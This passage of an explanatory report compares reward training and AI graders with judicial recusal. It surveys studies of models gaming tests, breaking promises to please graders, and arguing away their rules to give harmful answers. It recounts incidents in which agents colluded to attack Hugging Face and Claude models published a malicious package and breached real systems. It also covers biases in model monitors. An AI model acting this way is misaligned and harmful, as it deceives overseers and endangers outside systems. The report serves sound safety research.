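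Law mostly handles selection through rules about appointment and tenure rather than through recusal. U.S. federal judges hold office for life, so a government cannot remove those whose readings it dislikes. Developers cannot give a system in training similar tenure, because training is meant to change the system in response to its scores. Removing the grader after training does not help either, because an agent that already takes the narrow reading 90 per cent of the time will continue to do so.

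Turner's objection therefore defeats the case for copying recusal directly, since if an agent has only a habit, there is no temptation for recusal to remove. The argument from accuracy still holds, because an agent that training has selected for narrow readings will misread instructions more often than it should, whether or not it wants anything. The relevant safeguard is then the choice of what to reward during training.

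### Testing for a motive

Experiments can test whether a trained system also has something like a motive, since habits and motives lead to different behaviour. An agent with a fixed habit of rewriting tests should keep doing so whatever it has learned about its grader, but an agent that is trying to satisfy its grader should change its behaviour when that information changes.

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, used this difference to measure reward-seeking (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. They use "belief" to mean information that the model acts on as if it were true. Their definition of reward-seeking is looser than Turner's, because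 a model can meet it without being willing to abandon the task for the reward.

The researchers taught the model the grader's preferences by fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts. If they had stated the preferences in the prompt, a capable model might have disbelieved the statement or treated it as a test. They generated thousands of news articles, memos and style guides about a fictional world in which OpenAI's automatic graders reward one style of code and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents never showed a model acting on these preferences, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

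The measure, in the notation of their shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), is

grader gap = rate(G_f, D_¬f) − rate(G_¬f, D_f)

Here f is a feature of the code, such as building a list in one compact expression, and ¬f is its opposite, such as building it with a loop. G stands for the grader and D for the developer or another rival authority. The first term is how often f appears in the work of the copy trained on documents in which the grader rewards f and the developer prefers ¬f. The second is how often f appears in the work of the copy trained on the reverse preferences. The gap is 100 percentage points for a model that always follows the grader, −100 for one that always follows the developer, and zero for one that ignores both.

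The researchers set the grader against the developer because of what happened in a preliminary trial with a single authority. In that trial, they took a model they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents in which European Union law favoured compact expressions. The model reasoned that the leadership must endorse the law, and it adopted the style. It had followed the law for the sake of the leadership, an explanation that is much harder to sustain when the two authorities conflict.

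To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three more models, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the leadership. The measure correctly identified all three on short programming tasks. It did less well with the user-pleasing model on three other sets of tasks, where that model leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that model's training, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

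### What the reward-seeking experiments found

The main experiment used four saved versions, or checkpoints, of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed to improve capability and included no safety training. The researchers compared how much the model sided with the grader, users, the leadership and a fictional European law on three matters of coding style. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average tendency to side with the grader increased from the early checkpoints to the late ones, though the increase was clear on only some of the tasks. The gaps between the other authorities changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to authority in general.

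A second experiment replaced coding style with honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool, and then faced a task that it could complete only by using the tool. After training on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and the leadership demanded honesty, the late checkpoint broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. After training on documents with the preferences reversed, it did so 9 per cent of the time, even though the leadership in those documents wanted the task finished at any cost. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40 and 24 per cent.

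Before it saw any documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise about as often as it did in the 87 per cent condition, so the drop to 9 per cent is the informative result. If the model had only learned a fixed habit of finishing tasks, new information about the grader should not have changed its behaviour so much. A similar difference appeared in a test where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator.

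Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with test results as the reward. Both had learned to edit the test files, much like the agent in the calculation. On the choice between compact expressions and loops, gpt-oss-120b's average grader gap rose from 33 percentage points in the original model to 86 in the version that had learned to cheat. Kimi K2.5's rose only from 2 to 15. The fine-tuning documents never mentioned editing tests, and the choice between expressions and loops has nothing to do with cheating. Rewarding the narrow reading therefore seems to have made the first model more responsive to graders generally. Selection pressure may create something that works like a motive, though the Kimi result suggests that the motive need not be strong.

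These results don't refute Turner. No model had to choose between getting the reward and doing the task, so none could have shown that it was a reward optimizer in his sense. The evidence for an increase during training comes from a single run, mostly on short tasks, and from versions of o3 that OpenAI had not yet given safety training. Fine-tuning may also have changed the models in ways the researchers did not measure.

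Newer models show related signs. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, whose developers found internal signals that distinguish environments by how easy they are to exploit. When the developers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This is evidence that information about the grader affected the model's behaviour, but it does not show which side the model would favour in a conflict.

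### Other explanations

A simpler test on o3 checkpoints gives similar results but also shows how hard it is to identify a motive. In one example, a user asks for a random odd number, but stray text in the prompt indicates that a grader rewards even ones. A late checkpoint answered 4. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports that a late checkpoint followed such hints more often than an early one or the released o3. The late checkpoint did not follow them when the hint was labeled with a word like "cost" or "loss" instead of "reward". It sometimes followed them even when warned that a human would review its reasoning, and in some of those cases it reasoned that the warning was a bluff.

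In that test, the model's reasoning was so long and tangled that the researchers could not tell whether it pursued reward as an end in itself or as a means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself. Recusal law doesn't depend on the equivalent distinction in people. A judge who wants the fee to pay his daughter's school bills must withdraw just like one who enjoys being rich. The distinction could matter more for an AI system, because a model that satisfies graders only as a means to something else may stop once they can no longer affect it.

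*RL creates split personas*, an essay that offers a framework but no new experiments, doubts that there is a single tendency to please graders. It proposes that reinforcement learning teaches a model to adopt, in each kind of situation, whatever mix of values and beliefs was most likely to earn reward there. For example, if developers reward a model for giving a one-word answer whenever a prompt contains the word "banana", the model can learn to do this without representing a grader who likes short answers to questions about bananas. The essay suggests, more tentatively, that a model's talk about the grader may be a convenient justification for behaviour that training had already made likely.

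This is close to Turner's view, and it would make selection pressure the more basic kind of stake. But the essay concedes that this account doesn't really explain why models reason more about graders as training goes on. The account also doesn't obviously predict that fictional documents about a grader's taste in code would change how a model writes lists. Both accounts may be right about different models, or about the same model in different situations. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular range of tasks, and a model that follows graders when it writes code may not do so in ordinary conversation.

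The two accounts imply different behaviour in a deployed agent that nobody grades. If the agent has only a habit, it will keep rewriting tests when the work resembles its training. If it follows graders, its behaviour may depend on whether it mistakes something in the user's files for a sign of a grader. A judge who sells his shares before a case begins has no further reason to favour the company, but removing the grader from an AI system does not similarly ensure that it will read the user's instructions as she meant them.

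## Do trained models bend their rules towards what was rewarded?

Developers also give models written rules, usually in a document called a constitution or model spec. They may train the model on it or put it in the prompt. If earlier training rewarded something the document forbids, the model has to interpret a rule against what that training made it likely to do.

The rule can then fail in three ways. Suppose the constitution tells the coding agent never to change a test. The agent misreads the rule if it takes "test" to mean only files in a folder named "test", and edits a test stored elsewhere. It argues the rule away if it notes in its reasoning that the rule seems to cover the file, then finds a reason why it doesn't, such as that correcting an expected price is only maintenance. It breaks the rule knowingly if it accepts in its reasoning that the rule covers the file and edits the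 file anyway.

Clearer wording should prevent most misreadings, but it does less against an agent that argues rules away, because the agent can argue with the clearer wording too. An agent that knowingly breaks a rule already understands it. In Madison's terms, knowingly breaking a rule is a failure of integrity, while misreading it or arguing it away is a failure of judgment. Of the three, arguing a rule away best fits what psychologists call motivated reasoning, which is arguing towards a conclusion one was already inclined to reach.

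### When the reward comes before the rule

There is no experiment that rewards people for opposite readings of the same rule, but researchers can come close to one with language models. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) rewarded copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model from Meta, for one kind of answer and then gave them a constitution that called for the opposite.

Four of the five settings involved harmless advice. In two, the model had to recommend either a safe option with a guaranteed middling result or a risky one that might turn out better or worse. In the other two, it had to recommend either a benefit now or a larger benefit later. The researchers trained separate copies to prefer each of these four options. In the fifth setting, they used 300 harmful requests and rewarded answers that complied.

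For each question, the model wrote 16 responses, each with some reasoning followed by an answer. The researchers then trained it towards the highest-scoring response and away from the lowest-scoring one. They repeated this ten times over a set of about 230 questions. Apart from a penalty for bad formatting, they put no direct pressure on the reasoning.

They then tested the copies on about 60 new questions per setting, with the opposing constitution in the prompt. No reward depended on these answers. The longer a copy had trained, the less it followed the constitution, and the more its reasoning twisted the constitution's principles to fit the answer it gave. In one example, the constitution called for the option with the greatest long-term benefit. The model instead recommended the immediate option, misread a principle about helpfulness, and played down a principle about creating value by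 suggesting "I may not even need it in a year".

The harmless settings matter because a model that complies with harmful requests may only have lost its safety training, which would not show how rewards affect the reading of rules in general. Nobody trains models to refuse to recommend a delayed benefit, so that explanation doesn't fit there. The effect also ran in both directions, so it can't come from one option being easier to defend than the other. A copy rewarded for safe recommendations explained away a constitution that favoured risk, and a copy rewarded for risky recommendations explained away one that favoured safety.

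Howe and Carroll had another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, score the reasoning from 1 (entirely genuine) to 5 (entirely motivated). The average score rose over training in all five settings. One author also rated 50 examples, matching the model's score exactly in 27 cases and coming within one point in 46. All 50 came from a single setting, in which a copy trained to prefer the immediate benefit was given a constitution that favoured the delayed one, so the check is only weak evidence that the scores for harmful requests were right. The scoring model also made at least one clear mistake, giving a 1 to the reasoning about not needing the benefit in a year.

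The scoring model used signs such as logical jumps and vague statements, which a small model may also produce when it is confused. The constitution always required the opposite of the rewarded answer, so any failure to follow it looked like a lean towards the reward. Training copies on an unrelated reward would have shown how much of the failure came from further training in general.

The prompt may also have made the effect larger. In the harmless settings, it asked the model which answer it thought correct before having it go through the constitution step by step. This order encourages the model to defend a conclusion it has already stated. Similarly, Babcock's students showed a self-serving bias only when they knew their side before reading the file. Howe and Carroll reply that the model wrote everything in one response and had the constitution from the start. They also tried telling the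 model to follow the constitution rigorously. The copies then complied more on average, but in most settings their compliance still fell over training and their motivated reasoning still rose.

Howe and Carroll ran each experiment once, on one model, and reported no error bars. They also doubt that a leading developer would train a model entirely on answers that conflict with its constitution. They ask what would happen if only 5 per cent of the training data conflicted with it, but their experiments did not test this.

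### When the rule comes before the reward

Another objection is that the copies had little reason to treat the constitution as binding. They had been trained in one direction for ten rounds, and the constitution was only text in the prompt. Khursheed and colleagues reversed the order and trained the rules in first.

The researchers put gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with about 20 billion parameters, through what they call character training. The model trained first on documents describing the rules, then on sample answers whose reasoning took the rules into account, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which another model rewarded helpful answers that broke no rule. The five rules were to avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six listed cheeses. The original model had no preference for America or for those cheeses, so these two rules made it easy to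 see whether the training had worked. Afterwards the models almost always chose the listed cheese and the American company.

The researchers then applied "opposing RL", reinforcement learning that rewards breaking the rules. One version rewarded the model for answering harmful requests worded in a particular style and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain words. Before this training, the character-trained models gave harmful answers to at most 1.4 per cent of the restyled requests, and the original model to 8 per cent. Halfway through, the figures were 60 and 82 per cent. By the end, they were 85 to 91 per cent for the character-trained models and 92 per cent for the original model.

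Character training therefore delayed the change but did not prevent it. The rule against harm may have contributed little to the delay, because a model given the same training without that rule changed about as slowly. The reward for harmful answers seems to have caused most of the change. When the researchers replaced the harmful restyled requests with harmless ones, the rate of harmful answers rose only to about the original model's starting level.

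The models differed much more in how they reasoned. A separate model labelled the reasoning before each harmful answer given at the end of training. Before 92 per cent of these answers, the character-trained models reasoned that their rules did not apply, compared with 34 per cent for the original model after the same RL. One model reasoned that an improvised weapon was "just a small weapon". Another, which had a rule against serious harm, reasoned that a request about stolen card details was acceptable because the crime was non-violent. The original model often gave no justification and treated the request as an ordinary problem to solve.

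Part of this gap arose because the original model's reasoning seldom described the request as harmful or questioned whether to answer it. It did so before only 24 per cent of the model's seriously harmful answers, compared with about 86 per cent for the character-trained models. But even among these answers, the character-trained models narrowed the rule in about 72 per cent of cases and the original model in 25 per cent. Learning the rules seems to have made the models more likely to raise the issue and, when they did, more likely to narrow the rule.

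Character training had included examples in which the reasoning considered the rules before the answer. Opposing RL may have reversed the answer but left that habit in place, so the reasoning now had to conclude that the rules allowed the new answer. This would explain why the models with the most training on the rules argued with them the most, without implying that the rules taught the models to be devious. The researchers did not test this explanation.

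The researchers tested whether a rule is harder to argue away when it comes with a good reason, using three versions of the constitution. The first gave no reasons for its rules. The second presented them as binding because the constitution assigned them. The third derived the other rules from the pro-America one, so that the model should avoid harm because America's lead in AI depends on the world trusting American AI. After opposing RL, models trained on the three versions gave harmful answers about equally often. They also argued their rules away about as often and in the same way.

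That result conflicts with earlier work by Li and colleagues, cited by Khursheed and colleagues, which found that explaining the values behind rules made models less likely to reinterpret the rules. The new experiment put the models under more pressure by rewarding them for breaking the rules. However, each version of the constitution went through character training only once. National advantage is also an odd reason for not hurting people, and a more natural justification might have held up better.

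It helped only somewhat when the researchers kept rewarding compliance with the constitution on the other prompts, as the rate of harmful answers to restyled requests still reached 65 per cent. Showing the trained models the constitution again, or starting their reasoning with a reminder to check it, reduced harmful answers but left most of the effect in place.

Some of the character training survived. The preference for the listed cheeses mostly lasted, while the preference for America often faded. After learning to answer harmful requests, the original model lied under pressure more often, but the character-trained models lied barely more than before. Khursheed and colleagues also ran the opposing RL on coding tasks that rewarded cheating, and the character-trained models learned to cheat despite their rule against gaming evaluations. On short written tasks, which were unlike the coding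 tasks, they cheated about half as often as the original model did after the same training. The character training weakened most in behavior similar to what was rewarded, though learning to answer harmful requests also made every model take harmful actions more often in a separate test of agents.

A further experiment produced a different kind of reasoning. The researchers rewarded the original model for answering harmful requests only when the user claimed to be one of its graders. By the end of training, the reasoning before 94 per cent of its harmful answers explicitly gave the grader's preference for full answers as a reason to answer.

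These experiments used one small model and a deliberately artificial reward, and half the prompts in each training step had the special wording. Other models did most of the judging, but the main findings held when the researchers changed the judges.

### Attacks on real targets

Two incidents in 2026 involved far more capable models, and there is no sign that anyone meant to reward what the models did. Khursheed and colleagues suggest that rewards working against trained rules could be one factor in both incidents.

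In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its agents could break into software. Each agent had to exploit one specified weakness in a target program and retrieve a piece of hidden text, and was told that any other method would count as a failure. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets can't be broken in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, mostly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

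This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Its investigators worked at OpenAI for six days. They concluded that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board in the period before the attack quickly took part.

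This was knowing breach, because the agents, as METR describes them, had reasons for doing something they recognised as forbidden and did not rely on a convenient reading of their instructions. Their beliefs about the grader also seem to have guided them. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the hidden text without breaking into anything, but they thought the scorer would read the record of their work and reject an answer obtained that way. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have got full marks without attacking anyone.

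The incident is weaker evidence about the cause, because METR did not examine how training had produced the behaviour. Some agents may have treated requests from other agents as instructions, and one researcher noted that they had been trained to cooperate in certain cases. METR relied on AI models to read most of about 1,300 very long transcripts, and found that these models often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about.

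The incidents involving Claude, Anthropic's model family, also began in security tests. The models had to break into a fictional company's system and retrieve a hidden text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected to the real internet.

One of the models, Claude Mythos 5, planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public library that most Python software comes from. When it ran into protection against automated sign-ups there, it noted in its reasoning that this "smells like the REAL internet". At the next step, it reasoned that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real and unacceptable attack, then concluded that the internet it had reached was probably simulated. It eventually published the package, 15 outside systems installed it, and the model used a password that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

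Mythos 5's arguments were about the facts that would have made the rule against attacking real systems apply, not about whether such attacks would be wrong. In a liquor possession case, an interested judge can similarly leave the law unchanged and find that the defendant did possess the liquor.

Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), described three such cases and treated them as closer to operational failures, because the models' reasoning regularly called the internet a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic withdrew that interpretation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said.

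In that investigation, the company showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each result the model had received during the attack, one at a time and without the history. The copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the attack, the model's reasoning had clearly identified such signs in only about 1 per cent of its actions. The comparison isn't entirely fair to the model, because the copies did not have the instructions saying there was no internet access, which gave the model a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation. But the instructions can hardly explain the whole difference. Over almost 1,900 actions, the model never ran a systematic test of whether its surroundings were real.

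Claude Opus 4.7 made a different error. It recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the company had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic replayed parts of the attack with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often. The model therefore seems to have misread what the task allowed, and to have done so carelessly, since it almost never questioned its assumption.

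A third model, built for internal research, did investigate whether the internet was real and decided that it was a complete replica. It later broke into other organisations' systems, recognised the name of a real company, and stopped. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that the model had scanned roughly 9,000 targets by then. It may have stopped by luck, since in replays from that point it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time.

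Anthropic also revised this model's instructions to say that it could end a task it could no longer complete, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. The model then gave up every time within four turns of finding that its original target had gone offline. This is the closest either incident comes to showing how behaviour changes when a stake is removed. But like the reform in Gujarat, the revision changed several things at once, because it gave the model a means of stopping and permission to use it, as well as a promise that it would not be penalised.

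It is unclear whether rewards produced the biased reasoning. Anthropic found examples of it in its reinforcement learning runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. That counts against the simplest version of Khursheed and colleagues' suggestion, at least for Claude. But Anthropic also found that biased reasoning became less common when it added training aimed at good conduct, so training does affect it. Anthropic is itself an interested interpreter of its models' conduct. Its second account was much less favourable to them than its first, and it has engaged METR to investigate independently.

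### Does the written reasoning cause the act?

Telling whether a model misread a rule, argued it away or knowingly broke it depends on what the model writes before it acts, but something else may determine what it does. Howe and Carroll distinguish unfaithful reasoning, which doesn't reflect the process that produced the answer, from motivated reasoning, in which that process leans towards a conclusion fixed in advance. Reasoning can be both faithful and motivated, as when a judge's written opinion records exactly how she talked herself into the convenient reading.

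In Khursheed and colleagues' experiment, the models' stated reasons cannot have been the whole cause of their answers. The models cited the content of the requests, but their behaviour depended on the wording. They still refused harmful requests in plain words while answering them in the restyled form. If a model had really answered because the crime was non-violent, it should have answered the plain version too, since the crime was the same.

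Anthropic found a similar gap in Mythos 5 by replaying the attack from just before the model committed to the upload. When the researchers added evidence that the internet was real, the share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet stopped it from uploading by the route it had chosen, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload in 22 per cent of the replays. The belief in a simulation that appeared in the model's reasoning was therefore mostly not what permitted the attack.

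The internal research model behaved differently. Anthropic replayed its reasoning with an inserted sentence, and the model backed off every time the sentence said that the company was real and never when it said that the internet was simulated. The conclusion in that model's reasoning therefore did affect what it did, although the researchers had written that conclusion. This may vary by model and task.

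Some of what looks like leaning towards a reward may also be a model's tendency to carry on with what it has started. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90 per cent of replays when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40 per cent when it came three turns earlier. This resembles self-attribution bias, a model's tendency to rate an action more favourably when the conversation presents it as the model's own. A model could have that tendency even if no reward had favoured the particular action.

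Motivated reasoning can also mislead other models that developers use to monitor a system, whether or not it caused the act. American courts avoid the equivalent question about judges with their average-judge test. Developers can do something similar by giving the same rule and facts to a copy of the model that has no history with the task, as Anthropic did. If the copy reads them differently, something in the first model's situation affected its reading, whatever reasons that model gave. But the copy had the same training, so this comparison cannot reveal a bias that the rewards built into both.

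## Does a separate grader restore the safeguard?

A fresh copy of a model has the same training as the original, but it did not take the action under review, and that difference alone can change its assessment. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate identical actions. In the baseline, the action appeared in a new conversation as the user's input. In the other versions, it appeared as the model's own work, and the model rated it either in the same reply or one turn later.

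Some of the actions were patches for faults in real software. For others, the researchers planted code comments that led the model to write insecure patches. The rest were computer tasks, such as dealing with scam e-mails or deciding whether to forward confidential documents.

The models often rated an action as more correct or less risky when it appeared as their own. In one setting, this made a model five times more likely to approve an insecure patch. In a simulation involving confidential documents, Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation and 0 when the leak appeared as its own act. Giving a model more room to reason did not consistently reduce this bias.

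This leniency raised the ratings of incorrect patches more than those of correct ones, so the ratings also became worse at telling them apart. Khullar and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A perfect rater scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. When the task was to judge whether code was correct, the AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's own from the turn before, and 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply. The rater therefore put about 1 pair in 100 in the wrong order in a fresh conversation, and about 11 in 100 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply. These figures come from that task alone and are not an average over the ten models.

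This bias comes from authorship, not reward. Nobody trained the models on their ratings or rewarded them for lenient ones, so they had no stake like the mayor's in *Tumey*. The closest legal parallel is the part of the federal recusal statute that disqualifies judges from cases they once worked on as lawyers, whether or not they stand to gain. Earlier training may still have contributed to the bias. Khullar and colleagues suggest that training models to act as coherent agents can distort their evaluations, but they did not test that explanation.

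The simplest remedy is to move the action into a new conversation. Developers may not realise they need to, because they often test a monitoring model on a fixed set of examples it didn't write. The bias is usually much weaker on such examples, so the monitor looks more reliable than it will be on its own work.

### Does it matter who the grader thinks wrote it?

Merely telling a model that it had written an insecure patch had little effect on how it rated the patch. On a ten-point scale, its ratings were typically within half a point of those it gave when the prompt named another author or no author.

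*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict this. The researchers had ten recent models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, so that prose style could not reveal which model had made a selection. They then paired selections that a grader had scored about equally without labels. The selections averaged about 4.9 on a scale from 1 to 7 when labelled "your own selection" and about 4.5 when labelled as another model's. It made no difference whether the label was true.

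The two results may be closer than they look, since a gap of 0.4 is about 7 per cent of Chae and colleagues' scale and half a point is 5 per cent of a scale from 0 to 10. The tasks also differ, because judging story elements is more a matter of taste than judging whether a patch is secure. Hiding the author's name from a grader is therefore a sensible precaution, but it would not have prevented the much larger shifts that Khullar and colleagues found.

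### Favouring one's own model, or its relatives

Even without a label, a grader might prefer its own work because it recognises the style or finds the text familiar. Researchers call this self-preference. It is hard to measure because a good model may rate its own answers highly when they are in fact good. In Chae and colleagues' unlabelled test, seven of the ten models scored their own selections above other models'. The difference largely disappeared once the researchers allowed for the quality of the selections and excluded two graders that gave almost everything similar scores.

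In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) reproduced four well-known studies of self-preference and attributed an average of 89.6 per cent of the measured effect to graders' uncertainty about which answer was right. After they corrected for this uncertainty, half of the reported effects were no longer statistically significant.

Some self-preference remains even when the right verdict is a matter of fact. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked twelve models whether programs would pass particular tests, then ran the tests. Most models were more likely to say that a failing program would pass if they had written it themselves, though a few showed no such tendency. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to make this mistake with its own programs, but its error rate was small,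 with 97 per cent of its verdicts correct overall.

A model may also be unable to see the fault in a program it wrote. If it misunderstands the problem when writing the program, it will probably misunderstand it in the same way when grading. This mistake would have the same effect in training as favouritism, because the faulty program would still earn the reward.

Using a different model from the same developer may not fully solve this. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested graders from four older families of openly available models, and no grader scored its own answers. They compared how different graders treated the same family's answers, because how much a grader favours its own family over others mostly reflects which family writes the best answers. Answers from the Qwen family received 62.0 per cent support from the Qwen grader and an average of 54.4 per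 cent from the other three, a difference of 7.6 percentage points. Across the four families, the difference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

Graders found text from their own family easier to predict, and allowing for this reduced their estimated preference for such text by 61 per cent. Familiarity may explain much of the preference, although the researchers treat the figure as descriptive, not as proof of a cause. The graders were also sensitive to the order of the answers, and the winner changed 55 per cent of the time when the researchers swapped two answers.

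Other studies differ on the size and even the direction of family preference. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), graders of medical answers ranked their own family's answers an average of 1.27 places higher than other graders did, but that average includes answers the grader itself had written. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports small preferences in the Gemma and Llama families, while a Qwen grader was slightly harsher on its own family than the other graders were. A developer that wants an independent grader should probably choose one from another family and check how it treats particular models. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of graders from five families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

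### Training on one's own score

Self-grading does more damage when the grade is also the reward. Africa and Ting rewarded two models according to the grades the models gave themselves. Llama-3.1-8B mostly gave up on the task. Mistral-7B still got 75 per cent of its sums right while inflating its grades, so Africa and Ting suggest that a capable enough model may both do the work and overrate it.

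*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a failure that took longer to appear. A model trained on its own assessments of its reasoning improved at first, and a developer who stopped training then would have seen no problem. With much more training, its accuracy fell sharply while its reward kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong solutions that it would assess as right.

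Giving the evaluator the correct answers to 1 per cent of the problems prevented the collapse. Similarly, the backcheckers in Gujarat repeated only a fifth of the auditors' readings. Independently checking a small share of self-assessments can make the rest more reliable, at least where somebody knows the right answers.

### How accurate must a separate grader be?

Suppose the developers of the coding agent, which can either repair the program or rewrite the tests, add a separate grader that examines what the agent changed. The grader catches the narrow reading with probability c and then pays nothing. Rewriting the tests used to earn 0.95 on average and now earns 0.95(1 − c). Trying to repair the program still earns 0.40. Training moves the agent away from the narrow reading only if

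0.95(1 − c) < 0.40

so c must be greater than 1 − 0.40/0.95, or about 0.58.

A grader that catches half of the rewrites slows the drift but does not reverse it. The narrow reading's advantage falls from 0.55 to 0.075, so the reading takes about 29 steps instead of 4 to grow from 10 per cent of attempts to half. A developer who checked after four steps might conclude that the grader had solved the problem.

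Graders also make the opposite mistake and reject good work. If the grader wrongly rejects a share w of successful repairs, trying to repair the program earns only 0.40(1 − w), and the condition becomes

c > 1 − 0.40(1 − w)/0.95

When the grader rejects a fifth of good repairs (w = 0.2), it must catch more than about 66 per cent of rewrites (c > 0.66). Making a grader stricter can therefore make it worse. A grader that catches 60 per cent of rewrites and never rejects a good repair is just good enough. If its developers make it stricter, so that it catches 65 per cent of rewrites but also rejects a fifth of good repairs, the agent starts drifting towards the narrow reading again.

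The threshold also depends on how hard the honest work is. The table gives the share of rewrites that the grader must catch.

| Repair attempts that succeed | Grader rejects no good repairs | Grader rejects 20% of good repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16% | 33% |
| 40% | 58% | 66% |
| 10% | 89% | 92% |

The grader therefore has to be most accurate on hard tasks, where checking the work is often hard too.

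*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a more lenient rule. In its model, training drives out bad answers as long as the grader accepts good answers more often than bad ones, however small the difference. The grader's errors then slow learning but don't change the final result. Under this rule, a grader that rejected a fifth of good repairs would only have to catch slightly more than a fifth of the rewrites.

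The rules differ because Rad and colleagues let training increase the share of correct answers directly. The agent in the example can only choose whether to attempt a repair, and 60 per cent of its attempts fail. A real agent can also get better at repairing programs, so the true threshold may lie between the two. But Rad and colleagues note that training cannot reinforce correct answers that a model never produces, so when successful repairs are very rare, the stricter threshold is probably the better guide.

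Experiments suggest that a grader's random errors do limited harm. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model on short Python problems and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of its answers. Reversing up to 20 per cent of the groups lowered the final score by less than one percentage point on average, although the margins of error allow for a larger loss. At 40 per cent, performance dropped substantially. The reversals mostly cancelled out, because an answer wrongly rewarded once would probably not be rewarded the next time. Plesner and colleagues did not test a grader that makes the same mistake every time.

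Too many wrong rejections can also prevent learning. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model learns to predict what an agent will see after each action. Training barely progressed when a grader rewarded predictions that could plausibly have come from a real environment, mainly because the grader rejected too many good ones. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) use what they call an appeals mechanism to estimate how often a grader rejects correct answers, and adjust the training to compensate.

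### Learning what the grader accepts

The calculation treats c as fixed, but a grader doesn't catch every kind of rewrite equally well. Suppose the agent takes the narrow reading in 10 per cent of its attempts. In nine out of ten of these, it deletes the failing tests, and the grader catches it 95 per cent of the time. In the rest, it makes a subtler change that the grader catches only 20 per cent of the time. On average the grader catches 87.5 per cent of rewrites, well above the threshold of 58 per cent.

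The crude rewrites soon disappear because they earn almost nothing. But the subtle ones earn 0.95 × 0.8, or 0.76, compared with 0.40 for an attempted repair. With the same step size as before, the subtle rewrites start at 1 per cent of attempts and overtake repairs after 13 steps. By then the unchanged grader misses most of the rewrites, because training has changed what it has to grade.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested whether a developer could predict which weakness a system would exploit first. They taught a small model to give 14 kinds of empty answer, some more often than others, then trained it on mathematics problems with a second model, the grader, as the only source of reward. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the model gave it by how often the grader accepted it. The model learned to exploit the grader in 12 of the 36 main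 runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The kind the grader accepted most often came first in only six.

Average accuracy was a poor predictor of whether models would exploit a grader. One grader was right on 97.9 per cent of ordinary answers and a related one on 93.3 per cent, yet models exploited the more accurate grader in all three runs on hard problems and the other in only one. All the exploitation occurred on hard problems. However, the researchers had planted the empty answers, and in three runs without planted answers the model did not learn to exploit the grader within 300 steps. A flaw in a grader does no harm in training until the system happens to try something that exploits it, but longer training gives the system more chances to do so.

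### Graders that reason

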